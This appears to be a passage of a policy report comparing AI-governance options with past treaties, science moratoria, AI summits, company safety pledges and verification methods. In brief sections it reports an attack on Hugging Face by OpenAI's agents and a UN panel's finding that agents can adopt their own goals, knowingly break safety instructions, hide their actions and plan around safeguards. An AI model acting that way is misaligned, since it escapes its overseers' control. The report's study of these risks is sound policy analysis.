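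The nuclear and chemical treaties separated peaceful from military uses of the same industries, because power stations run on uranium too weakly enriched for a bomb and no factory needs sarin. It is unclear whether AI has an equivalent dividing line. ControlAI and MIRI believe that existing or narrow models could provide most of AI's benefits. If they are right, a treaty could prohibit superintelligence and still preserve most of those benefits. Company leaders and Bostrom think the benefits most worth having would come from superintelligence itself.

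The great powers have also tended to accept limits only on weapons they valued little or could keep. The main exception is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to build nationwide defences against missiles. Each feared that such defences would provoke the other into building more missiles, and neither was sure that the defences would work. The treaty is the closest successful precedent for a mutual promise not to build a powerful system that did not yet exist, and it lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew in 2002.

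The last condition is shared fear. Wan and colleagues attribute the period of successful verification to mutual trust at a time of great vulnerability. They also suggest that each side had everything to lose from undetected cheating and no other way to discover it. This second explanation fits the cases better, because governments that trusted each other would have had little need for inspectors at their missile bases. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 led to a direct communications link and the test ban within a year.

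Yet Hiroshima was more frightening than the Cuban missile crisis and produced no agreement. The difference may lie in what each government feared. In 1946 the Soviet Union feared an American monopoly on the bomb, and the Americans feared Soviet cheating, so each saw the other's proposal as part of the danger. In 1962 both feared the same thing, an accidental war. The July attack by OpenAI's agents gave governments a concrete AI incident to worry about, but it killed nobody, and Trump still calls the larger danger a hoax. A worse accident could make an agreement easier if Washington and Beijing both blamed the technology, but it might make one harder if they blamed each other.

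## What agreements on science and the environment show

Frontier AI is mainly a commercial product, unlike missiles and nerve gas. Agreements on pollution and biological research are closer precedents in this respect, because they limited things that companies were selling or that scientists wanted to do. Some of these agreements had measurable effects, but economists still disagree about whether others had any.

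### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before researchers had confirmed that CFCs were causing the hole.

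The original Montreal Protocol only required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. But members could tighten the cuts by a two-thirds vote that bound everyone, without ratifying a new agreement. In 1990 they decided to phase CFCs out by 2000, and two years later they moved the date to 1996. Developing countries had more time, but the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* stresses that both groups accepted binding commitments with dates and measurable amounts.

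Countries had two further reasons to join. Members stopped trading the controlled chemicals with outsiders. The Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story* explains that this removed the competitive advantage of staying out. Richer members also set up a Multilateral Fund to pay for new equipment and training in poorer countries. China and India joined only after governments had agreed to create the fund.

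Divisions within industry also helped. Some large American companies were already patenting replacement chemicals and expected to gain if the treaty spread their use worldwide, according to Balsillie Papers' *Global Climate Policy Durability Amid American Backtracking*. Sceptics accuse AI executives of wanting rules that favour their own companies. The same charge would have been partly true of these chemical companies, and their self-interest made the treaty easier to agree.

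### What the ozone treaty achieved

Every country has ratified the Montreal Protocol. Since about 2000, the level of ozone-depleting chemicals over Antarctica has fallen about a third of the way back to where it was before the ozone hole appeared. *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), cites a 2022 forecast that the ozone layer would recover by around 2066 over Antarctica and by 2040 over most of the world.

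The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor measure of how well the treaty works. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years because of an unusually powerful polar vortex, a ring of wind around Antarctica that traps cold air. Paul Newman, who long led NASA's ozone research, estimated that the 2026 hole could have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if the chemicals had stayed at their peak level (NOAA (2026)). Scientists can make this estimate because they understand the chemistry well, but nobody could calculate in the same way how much damage an AI treaty had prevented.

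The protocol also has gaps. Negotiators exempted ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw materials for other products. They assumed that only 0.5% of these "feedstocks" would escape and that production would decline, but Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found that both assumptions were wrong. Production has grown, and the trade publication Refindustry reports that 3.6% typically escapes. Scientific Frontline's *Industrial chemicals delay recovery of the ozone layer* (2026) puts the resulting delay in the ozone layer's recovery at about seven years. The exceptions in MIRI's draft AI treaty could also grow well beyond what the drafters expect.

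At least one group of producers broke the Montreal Protocol's ban on CFC-11. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of the chemical had been rising, although production should have ended worldwide by 2010, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell sharply. According to EIA (2025), an environmental campaign group, the episode led members to identify weaknesses in the protocol's institutions. Monitoring stations detected emissions that were absent from official reports because CFC-11 mixes into air that anyone can sample, whereas a secret AI training run leaves no comparable trace in the atmosphere.

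Some of the replacements for CFCs turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 members agreed in Kigali to reduce those too. World production and use of these gases peaked in 2023, and almost all members have met their first targets, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). Funding is now a problem. An expert panel estimated that the Multilateral Fund needed between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029 (allAfrica, *Rwanda*, 2026), but in November members approved $695 million (EcoPortal, *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares*, 2026).

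### Why the climate agreements did less

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits on greenhouse gases, but only for industrial countries. The United States signed it but never ratified it. The industrial countries that ratified it promised to cut emissions by an average of 4.2% from 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012. Most did, but global emissions still rose by 50% from 1990, largely because of growth in China and other parts of Asia, according to The Scientist's *The Legacy of Kyoto*. Russia and some of its neighbours had met their targets before they signed, because their industries had collapsed along with the Soviet Union.

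A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall, plus 30%, in the next round, but it could avoid the penalty by staying out of that round. Canada, Japan and Russia all stayed out, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Twelve Years Ago, the Kyoto Protocol Set the Stage*, though not all of them had missed their targets.

Economists disagree about whether Kyoto reduced emissions. In *Analysing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies*, Almer and Winkler (2015) compared each country that had a target with a "synthetic" version of it, a weighted mix of places without targets whose earlier emissions had followed a similar path. They found no significant effect for any major emitter. Nada Maamoun of the University of Hamburg argues in Climate Foresight's *Success or failure?* that the fair test is what emissions would have been without the protocol. Almer and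 Winkler tried to estimate this, so the dispute is about which estimate to believe. In a newer study, Ngo and Tiwari call the evidence inconclusive, perhaps because countries ratified and carried out their commitments at different times.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 covers both rich and poor countries, but each government sets its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World* records that the United States has left twice, most recently on 27 January 2026. Supporters say the agreement has still changed governments' plans. UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft decision from the UN climate conference in November, states that expected warming has fallen from more than 4°C, on some earlier projections, to about 2.6°C if countries fully carry out their current plans.

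This figure describes promises, and the governments that made them assessed their own work. Solar panels and batteries have also become much cheaper, which would have reduced emissions even without a treaty. Supporters can reply that national targets helped create the market that lowered those prices. Both claims are probably true, but nobody has convincingly separated the two effects.

Costs explain much of the difference between the ozone and climate agreements. CFCs mattered to a few industries, whereas fossil fuels still supply about four-fifths of the world's energy. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has compared American estimates of each treaty's costs and benefits for the United States. The expected benefits of the Montreal Protocol were far larger than its costs, and the country would have gained even if no other country had cut CFCs. The expected costs of the Kyoto Protocol were much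 larger than its benefits.

Companies could replace CFCs within a few years, but in 1997 nobody had an affordable replacement for most coal and oil. The threat to stop trading in CFCs was believable because carrying it out cost members little, whereas few governments would have cut off a large trading partner for burning coal. An AI treaty that copied the Montreal Protocol's trade rules could therefore repeat its success only if members could bear the cost of using them.

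### When scientists stopped themselves

Scientists have sometimes restrained their own work without waiting for a treaty. The 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development cited dangerous technologies that society had already paused, including human cloning and changes to the human germline, the DNA that people pass on to their children.

The best-known moratorium concerned recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new antibiotic resistance or genes from tumour viruses. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most work could resume with precautions matched to the risk, but that the most dangerous experiments should wait.

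Researchers had given up a small set of experiments for about seven months, bound only by the opinion of their colleagues. From 1976 the US National Institutes of Health set rules for the laboratories it funded, and those that broke them could lose their grants. In 1977 a team in San Francisco, competing to copy the gene for insulin, used a piece of bacterial DNA before officials had certified it as safe. The team destroyed the results and began again with approved material.

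Supporters regard Asilomar as a success, since genetic engineering became a large industry without the feared epidemics. But the early fears turned out to be exaggerated, and officials relaxed the rules within a few years, so the good outcome does not prove the precautions were necessary. The organisers also left biological weapons off the agenda while the Soviet Union was secretly bringing genetic engineering into its weapons programme.

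Critics complain that the scientists decided almost everything among themselves. Residents had more say in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the city council suspended some of the research at Harvard and MIT in 1976. A board of local people, most of them not scientists, questioned experts for several months and then recommended that the work go ahead with extra safeguards. This is good evidence that ordinary people can judge a technical risk when they have time to study it, although the board considered laboratories in only one city.

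### Cloned and edited babies

Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Dozens of countries have since outlawed attempts to clone a human baby, and no case has been confirmed. National laws, medical regulators and research funders enforce these limits. No worldwide treaty bans human cloning for reproduction, and the United States has no federal law that expressly forbids it.

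After 2001, the UN tried to write a treaty against human cloning. Nearly every government wanted to ban cloning to produce babies, but some also insisted on banning the cloning of embryos for medical research. In 2005 the General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration. Governments negotiating over superintelligence could lose a widely supported ban in the same way if they tied it to limits on ordinary AI.

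Human cloning was easy to give up. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, so anyone trying the method on people could expect many failed pregnancies. Few people wanted a cloned child, and those who could not conceive had other treatments. The case shows that a taboo can last for decades, but it doesn't show that one would last if breaking it were very profitable.

Scientists had less success with gene editing. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was broad agreement in society. Three years later the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Several foreign scientists had known of his plans and some had objected privately, but none stopped him. A third edited child was born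 in 2019.

A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison in December 2019, and China later specifically criminalized implanting edited or cloned human embryos. Other scientists called for a worldwide moratorium, but governments did not write a treaty. No further births have come to light, though investors have begun to fund American start-ups that hope to make embryo editing safe. The norm against implanting edited embryos failed to prevent the first breach but probably discouraged others, because He lost his job and his freedom instead of gaining the fame he seems to have expected. Punishing the first offender would come too late if a superintelligence escaped control.

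### The call not to build mirror life

The closest parallel to the demand for a ban on superintelligence is the more recent call to halt the creation of mirror life. Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and living things use only one form of each of their main building blocks. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 researchers warned that such a bacterium might evade many of the immune defences of people, animals and plants and multiply unchecked, as Axios' *Scientists call for halt on creation of "mirror life"* (2024) reported.

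Nobody has made mirror bacteria. Two of the 38 who gave the warning wrote in Think Global Health that it might become possible within 10 to 30 years, and that some of the group had spent years working towards it. The group had recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless "compelling evidence" emerged that these would be safe, according to Chemistry World. The Statement on Superintelligence also puts the burden of proof on those who claim the technology would be safe.

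The researchers gave up a scientific ambition indefinitely but expected to lose little else. Mirror molecules might make longer-lasting drugs, but chemists can produce them without a mirror organism, which NTI's *Risky Business* says would have "no practical benefit". Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts mirror life with nuclear weapons, which gave their owners a strategic advantage and already existed when scientists raised the alarm.

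So far, researchers and their funders have mainly had to enforce the restraint on themselves. Some scientists are pressing for a ban or heavy restrictions (Cara 2026, *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*), but *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein 2026) still described policy discussions as "emerging" in November 2026.

They also disagree about where to draw the line. According to BBC Science Focus, the UN's scientific advisory board found in March 2026 that laboratories had already built several of the parts, including enzymes that copy mirrored genetic material. Each part may be useful, and none is dangerous by itself. AI developers face a similar difficulty because many improvements that make current models more useful may also bring superintelligence closer.

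### What 224 studies found about treaties

Advocates can choose case studies that suit their argument. Steven Hoffman and colleagues tried to avoid this with a statistical review, published in *PNAS* in 2022. They searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies that had measured the effects of treaties. Only 82 gave enough detail to combine, and the analysis covered 53 treaties, according to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*. Their earlier plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, included comparisons of policy fields and types of enforcement, so they did not choose those comparisons after seeing the results.

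The studies measured things as different as trade and child labour. To compare them, the reviewers converted each result into a Z-statistic:

*Z* = estimated effect ÷ standard error.

The standard error measures how uncertain an estimate is. If a treaty had no effect, chance alone would produce an estimate more than about two standard errors from zero only about one time in twenty.

Poirier and Hoffman, two members of the review team, report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that only treaties on trade and finance consistently had the intended effects. The reviewers found no measurable benefit overall from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. Countries that joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had worse records on some measures, including child labour.

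In these weaker fields, the only design choice associated with better results was enforcement, meaning penalties such as fines or expulsion from a treaty body. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. If the same is true of AI, the incident reports and published test results in the September call and the Paris Call will achieve little unless governments attach penalties to them.

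Treaties negotiated by fewer countries also tended to do better, which favours talks between the United States and China over a UN conference. Effects were larger at the time of signing than later. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that the negotiations and the attention they attract may change behaviour more than the legal text does.

The review's method has serious limits. Governments choose which treaties to join, so members may have behaved differently from non-members anyway. Governments also choose the terms, and they may accept penalties mainly where they already intend to comply, which would make enforcement look more effective than it is. They may also insist on oversight where they expect cheating, which would make oversight look useless. Finally, a Z-statistic shows how strong the evidence is that an effect differs from zero, not how large the effect is, so a small study can miss an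 important effect.

Some of the treaties most relevant to AI are hard to study this way or fall outside the review, which excluded bilateral agreements such as New START. Once every country has joined a treaty, as with Montreal, researchers have no non-members to compare with members. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that some treaties may lack rigorous studies, but their paper's title omits this caveat.

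Other methods can produce different results. Isaksen (2018) estimated how emissions of three kinds of air pollution would have changed without the protocols that limited them, and concluded that the protocols had caused sizeable reductions. The review is still a good reason to doubt that signing a treaty is enough, but it cannot show that a well-designed AI treaty would fail.

### Whether AI is more like ozone, climate or cloning

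| | Commercial value when people proposed limits | Substitutes | Who would have to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Moderate, in a few industries | Nearly ready | A small number of chemical companies |
| Fossil fuels | Enormous | Expensive in the 1990s, much cheaper now | Almost everyone |
| Human cloning | Very small | Other fertility treatments | Any laboratory with the skill |
| Mirror bacteria | None | Other ways to make mirror molecules | A few research groups, perhaps more later |
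| Today's frontier AI | Very large | Older and narrower models, for some uses | A few companies and those close behind |
| Superintelligence | None yet, but investors expect a great deal | Disputed | At first, the same companies |

The last column gives some grounds for optimism. With so few producers, members of an agreement could refuse to sell AI chips to outsiders, much as members of the Montreal Protocol refused to trade CFCs with non-members. They could also offer poorer countries computing power instead of money from a fund like Montreal's. This argument holds for now, but it weakens as more developers catch up.

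Pessimists compare AI with fossil fuels, because all kinds of businesses already use it and governments want it for economic growth and their armed forces. They are probably right about a general limit on AI. A country that gave up frontier models would lose far more than one that gave up CFCs, and would have a strong reason to stay outside an agreement or quietly break it.

Campaigners for a ban can reply that they want to prohibit only superintelligence, which, like mirror life, does not exist yet, so no business would have to give up a product it already uses. But the researchers who warned about mirror bacteria saw little to gain from making them, while leading AI companies are raising money partly on the promise of superintelligence. Some people also expect superintelligence to cure ageing or win wars, which hardly anyone expects of mirror bacteria.

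AI resembles fossil fuels in its commercial value, but it has few producers, as ozone-depleting chemicals did. If ControlAI and MIRI are right that narrower or existing models are good substitutes, a ban on superintelligence would be much more like the Montreal Protocol than the Kyoto Protocol. Chemical companies became easier to regulate once they had substitutes to sell, and AI companies might too if they could earn as much from models that the ban allowed.

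## What AI summits and company pledges have delivered

Since November 2023, governments and companies have made promises about frontier AI at four international summits and in bodies that work between summits. These promises are more direct evidence of how an AI agreement might turn out than treaties on weapons and pollution. The record is short and almost none of the promises are legally binding, but it shows which ones governments and companies kept when nobody could force them to.

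### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union. They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through deliberate misuse or because people failed to control them. They promised to study the risks together, write their own policies and meet again in 2024, and they noted that national approaches might differ. A government could hardly break such general promises, and the main achievement was that the United States and China signed the same description of the danger.

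A smaller group met on the second day to discuss testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies or laboratories as participants, but not China. Four developers agreed to allow testing of their models before release. Almost six months later, three had not given Britain's new AI Safety Institute pre-release access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The promise eventually had some effect. By the end of 2024, the British and American institutes had tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

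At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish rules for handling severe risks. Governments promised to develop proposals on when a model's risks become too severe, for discussion before the next summit, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The joint statement from the next summit contained no such threshold, and in September 2026 leaders were still only exploring an institution that might use one. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) notes that China did not sign the Seoul leaders' declaration, although it signed at Bletchley and in Paris.

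France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit, dropping the word "safety". HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* lists innovation, jobs, sustainability and avoiding concentrated markets among the joint statement's priorities. "Safe" is one of seven adjectives describing the AI that signatories want. Business Standard counted 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union as signatories, about twice as many as at Bletchley.

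The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's declaration, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned against excessive regulation. The British government said the declaration was not clear enough about how global governance would work in practice and did not properly address national security.

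India held the fourth meeting, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. Nearly 90 countries and international organisations endorsed its declaration, including the United States, Britain and China. The declaration is voluntary and deals mostly with spreading the benefits of AI. Leading developers also promised to share data on how people use their models and to test them in more languages, but neither promise limits what a company may build. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said his government rejected global governance of AI altogether.

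Some of the reasons for the change of subject were respectable. Most of the countries that joined after Bletchley have no frontier developer, and getting access to AI was a more pressing problem for them than controlling it. But the hosts also wanted investment (Macron announced €109 billion at the Paris summit), and the new American administration saw safety rules as an obstacle. The danger that worried the Bletchley signatories remained. Two months after the New Delhi summit, Anthropic judged its Mythos model too dangerous for wide release.

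### What brought safety back

An attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July, rather than the summits, brought safety back to the top of the agenda. In early August, in one of the first official responses, the White House reviewed a framework for evaluating models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and others, but would not release it to the public, as Forlini reported in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework it reviewed today* (2026). Other governments had not seen the framework, so they could not copy or criticise it.

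By contrast, on 21 September, the day Finland and Norway released their call for control of frontier AI, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its assessment of the attack. Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said that researchers had long feared the combination of an AI with a misaligned goal, enough ability to act on that goal, and surroundings that let it do so. He said in the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that all three had occurred at once in July "in a real system, not a laboratory".

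The panel drew two lessons. The obvious one is that OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity, which a company can fix. The more serious one is that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. If so, better cybersecurity may not be enough, because agents might come to understand today's safeguards well enough to plan around them. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable.

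Four days later, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it was assessing. These ties are a fair reason to want fuller disclosure, but they cast more doubt on the panel's interpretation of the attack than on the basic facts, which readers can compare with METR's separate account.

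### What the standing bodies can do

Several permanent bodies and processes now deal with international AI policy. None of them can stop a company from training or releasing a model.

| Body or process | What it does | Main limit on its power |
|---|---|---|
| Network of government AI institutes | Compares testing methods and runs joint tests | Cannot make a company hand over a model |
| International AI Safety Report | Reviews the scientific evidence | Recommends no policies |
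| G7 Hiroshima process | Publishes companies' own reports on their safety practices | Nobody audits the answers |
| Council of Europe convention | Commits members to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when AI is used | Needs five ratifications to take effect, and excludes national defence |
| UN scientific panel | Writes annual reports and briefs on urgent subjects | May not prescribe policy or study military AI |
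| UN Global Dialogue | Brings all UN members together once a year | Takes no binding decisions |

Ten governments and the European Union laid the groundwork for the institute network in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). The network first met in San Francisco that November, without China. Like the summits, its members later changed their vocabulary. In 2025 Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new names may have helped the institutes survive a change of government in Washington, and their staff still test models for dangerous abilities.

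Unlike the network's other members, the European Union's AI Office is backed by law. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Other institutes mostly depend on companies' goodwill for access, and a company could refuse access next time if an institute's report is critical.

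Governments promised the International AI Safety Report, also led by Bengio, at Bletchley, and it is probably the promise from that summit they have kept best. An interim version came out in time for Seoul, the first full edition before Paris, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) shortly before New Delhi. The United States backed the first full edition but not the 2026 edition.

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, agreed on a code of conduct for AI developers in October 2023. Companies can now volunteer to answer a standard set of questions about how they follow it, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) publishes the answers. This makes companies easier to compare, but a company with something to hide can decline to take part.

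The convention is the only treaty among these arrangements. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened it for signature in September 2024. Longterm Wiki's *International Coordination Mechanisms* counted 17 signatories and three ratifications in January 2026, two short of the five needed for the convention to take effect. Much of that page is machine-written, so the count is only a rough guide. Even in force, the convention would do little about frontier AI, because countries that join may choose how to apply it to private companies and may exempt activities that protect national security.

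The UN panel and the Global Dialogue have the widest membership. The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 experts in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The experts serve in a personal capacity, and UN officials are not allowed to review or approve their findings. This helps explain how the panel could publish such a blunt brief within weeks of the attack. The panel's reports go to the Dialogue, where governments can discuss them but don't have to act on them.

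### Who kept the Seoul promise

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies signed in Seoul, are the best test of voluntary pledges because they had a deadline and a product that anyone could look for. In the text that AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, each company undertook to:

- publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the summit in France;
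- set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without further safeguards;
- explain what it would do if a model reached them, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not bring the risks back below them.

Companies chose their own thresholds and could later change their approach if they publicly explained why. The last promise was still remarkable because competitors agreed in writing that each would stop in some circumstances, with no exception for what the others were doing.

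Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to twenty. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* recorded their status just after the deadline of 10 February 2025.

| Status in March 2025 | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI (draft only) |
| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung |
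| Published nothing | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

At most 12 of the 20 companies therefore met the deadline, or 10 of the original 16. Ten months later, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) still listed the same 12, so the others apparently felt little pressure to catch up. None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). However, *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) notes that 17 Chinese companies had signed a similar set of commitments at home.

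Some companies published a framework but did not keep the whole promise. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, found that most of the original sixteen had failed on at least one component, including Meta and xAI, which had published documents, and Mistral, which had not (Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025)). METR found in December 2025 that only eight of the twelve frameworks included conditions for halting development.

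Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the Seoul summit, so they would have had them without the pledge made there. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) similarly found that the first companies to sign an earlier set of American pledges scored highest, perhaps because the pledges suited what they were already doing. But Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published their frameworks in early February 2025, just as the deadline arrived, and the Seoul pledge very likely influenced that timing.

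### What independent graders found

SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored the twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) reports scores from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and seven got no marks for internal audit. Many used phrases such as "may consider" when describing the decision to pause.

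Nuclear engineers had decades to develop their methods, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in a young field. Their most telling figure compares AI companies only with each other. A company that matched the best existing practice among its competitors on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The scores rate companies' written frameworks, not their conduct, so a careful company with a vague framework would score poorly.

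The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, also assesses companies' conduct. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June, before the attack on Hugging Face.

| Company | Overall grade | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C− | F |
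| Z.ai | D− | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and one of its 37 indicators is whether people at a company have endorsed the institute's Statement on Superintelligence. This is a poor measure of how safely a company works, but it is unlikely to have changed the overall findings, since SaferAI used a different method and also found low standards, with Anthropic ranked first.

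OpenAI disclosed that outside testers had finished examining a model only after "some period of broad internal use", and it told the institute that it had no written requirement to notify any external body of a serious incident. Both findings look worse after July, when a model that OpenAI had not released attacked Hugging Face.

The reviewers' most serious finding was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause on their own. Anthropic had committed to pausing if its safeguards fell short. In version 3.0 of its policy, it committed only to considering a pause, depending partly on what its competitors were doing. METR's *Published company policies* dates that version to February 2026, the month of the New Delhi summit.

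Anthropic made the familiar argument that stopping alone may only help less careful rivals. It may well be right, but it could have made the same argument in May 2024, when it signed without any condition about what rivals did. By the summer of 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing, provided that well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on identical and verifiable terms. Meeting those terms would probably require an international agreement first, whereas each company could have kept its earlier promise by itself. The Future of Life Institute points out that neither company said what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would decide.

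### Groundwork for law, or a substitute for it

Supporters of voluntary pledges say the pledges prepare the way for binding rules, because companies try out a practice, officials learn which parts work, and legislators then require it of everyone. This has already happened with safety frameworks. Signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to giving the AI Office a framework that meets set criteria, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish one and comply with it. Mistral never published the framework it promised in Seoul, but it has signed the European code and so has committed to giving the AI Office one.

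Critics reply that pledges give governments an excuse to delay legislation. When Computer Weekly asked the British government in May 2024 whether voluntary commitments were enough and when it would push for mandatory ones, a spokesperson answered that "the agreements reached in Seoul today speak for themselves". The companies got good publicity that day, but eight of them did not keep their pledges. The statistical review of treaties by Hoffman and colleagues partly supports this criticism, since it found that transparency without penalties made no measurable difference.

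Turning a pledge into law can also weaken the pledge. California may fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear what would count as a breach. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague, because prosecutors can more easily check a specific promise, such as one to pause at a measurable threshold. Anthropic loosened its pause commitment less than two months after the law took effect. No evidence shows that the law was the reason, but lawyers at any company would have noticed the incentive. Legislators could remove it by specifying what a framework must at least contain, as the European code does with measurable levels of risk.

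So far, the optimists have been mostly right about disclosure, and the critics have been mostly right about limits. Publishing a framework was voluntary in 2024, but California now requires the largest developers to do it. Companies also pledged in 2024 to stop at a dangerous threshold, but they have since weakened that promise, and no legislature has imposed a general duty to stop.

The next two years should show whether limits will become law, as disclosure requirements have. Readers could check each of the following by the end of 2028.

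| What to check | If pledges are groundwork | If pledges are a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement in Europe and California | Officials penalise a developer, or make it rewrite a framework | Graders keep finding breaches and officials do nothing |
| Promises to pause | Measurable conditions return to the frameworks, or a law requires them | Every promise still depends on what competitors do |
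| The risk thresholds that governments promised in Seoul | Governments agree on at least one, perhaps at the 2027 summit in Switzerland | Another declaration without a number in it |
| Testing by government institutes | More countries give their institutes a legal right of access | Companies still decide what the institutes may see |

A new law would not by itself show that the pledges had contributed, because another accident like the one in July could push legislators to act even if no one had signed anything in Seoul. The law's text would be better evidence. If it took its thresholds from company frameworks and assigned testing to existing institutes, the pledges would deserve some of the credit. Debates over failed bills would be just as informative, especially if ministers opposed the bills on the grounds that companies had already promised to act responsibly.

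## Whether an AI agreement could be verified

A limit on training is much harder to verify than a company's promise in Seoul to publish a safety framework, because anyone could check whether the framework had been published. To verify a training limit, inspectors would have to establish who holds advanced chips, what those chips are being used for and what the resulting models can do.

How much inspectors need to know depends on the agreement. To verify a rule that well-known companies must test models before release, they would mainly need access to those models. MIRI's proposed halt would require them to find every cluster in the world with more capacity than 16 H100 chips, including any that a government was trying to hide.

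In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) are fairly optimistic that states could eventually build six largely independent layers of verification, each able to verify compliance on its own. The layers are security features inside chips, devices on network cables, sensors that measure signals such as power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. But they studied only projects that use thousands of chips for months, so their conclusion supports a limit on the largest training runs much better than it supports MIRI's limit.

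The times below for checking workloads and for secure chips come from published estimates. Those for factory tracking and inspection are rough guesses.

| Method | What it can detect | Does it work today? | Time to deploy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips from the factory | New chips going to undeclared buyers | In part, through export controls | Months, if the producing countries agree |
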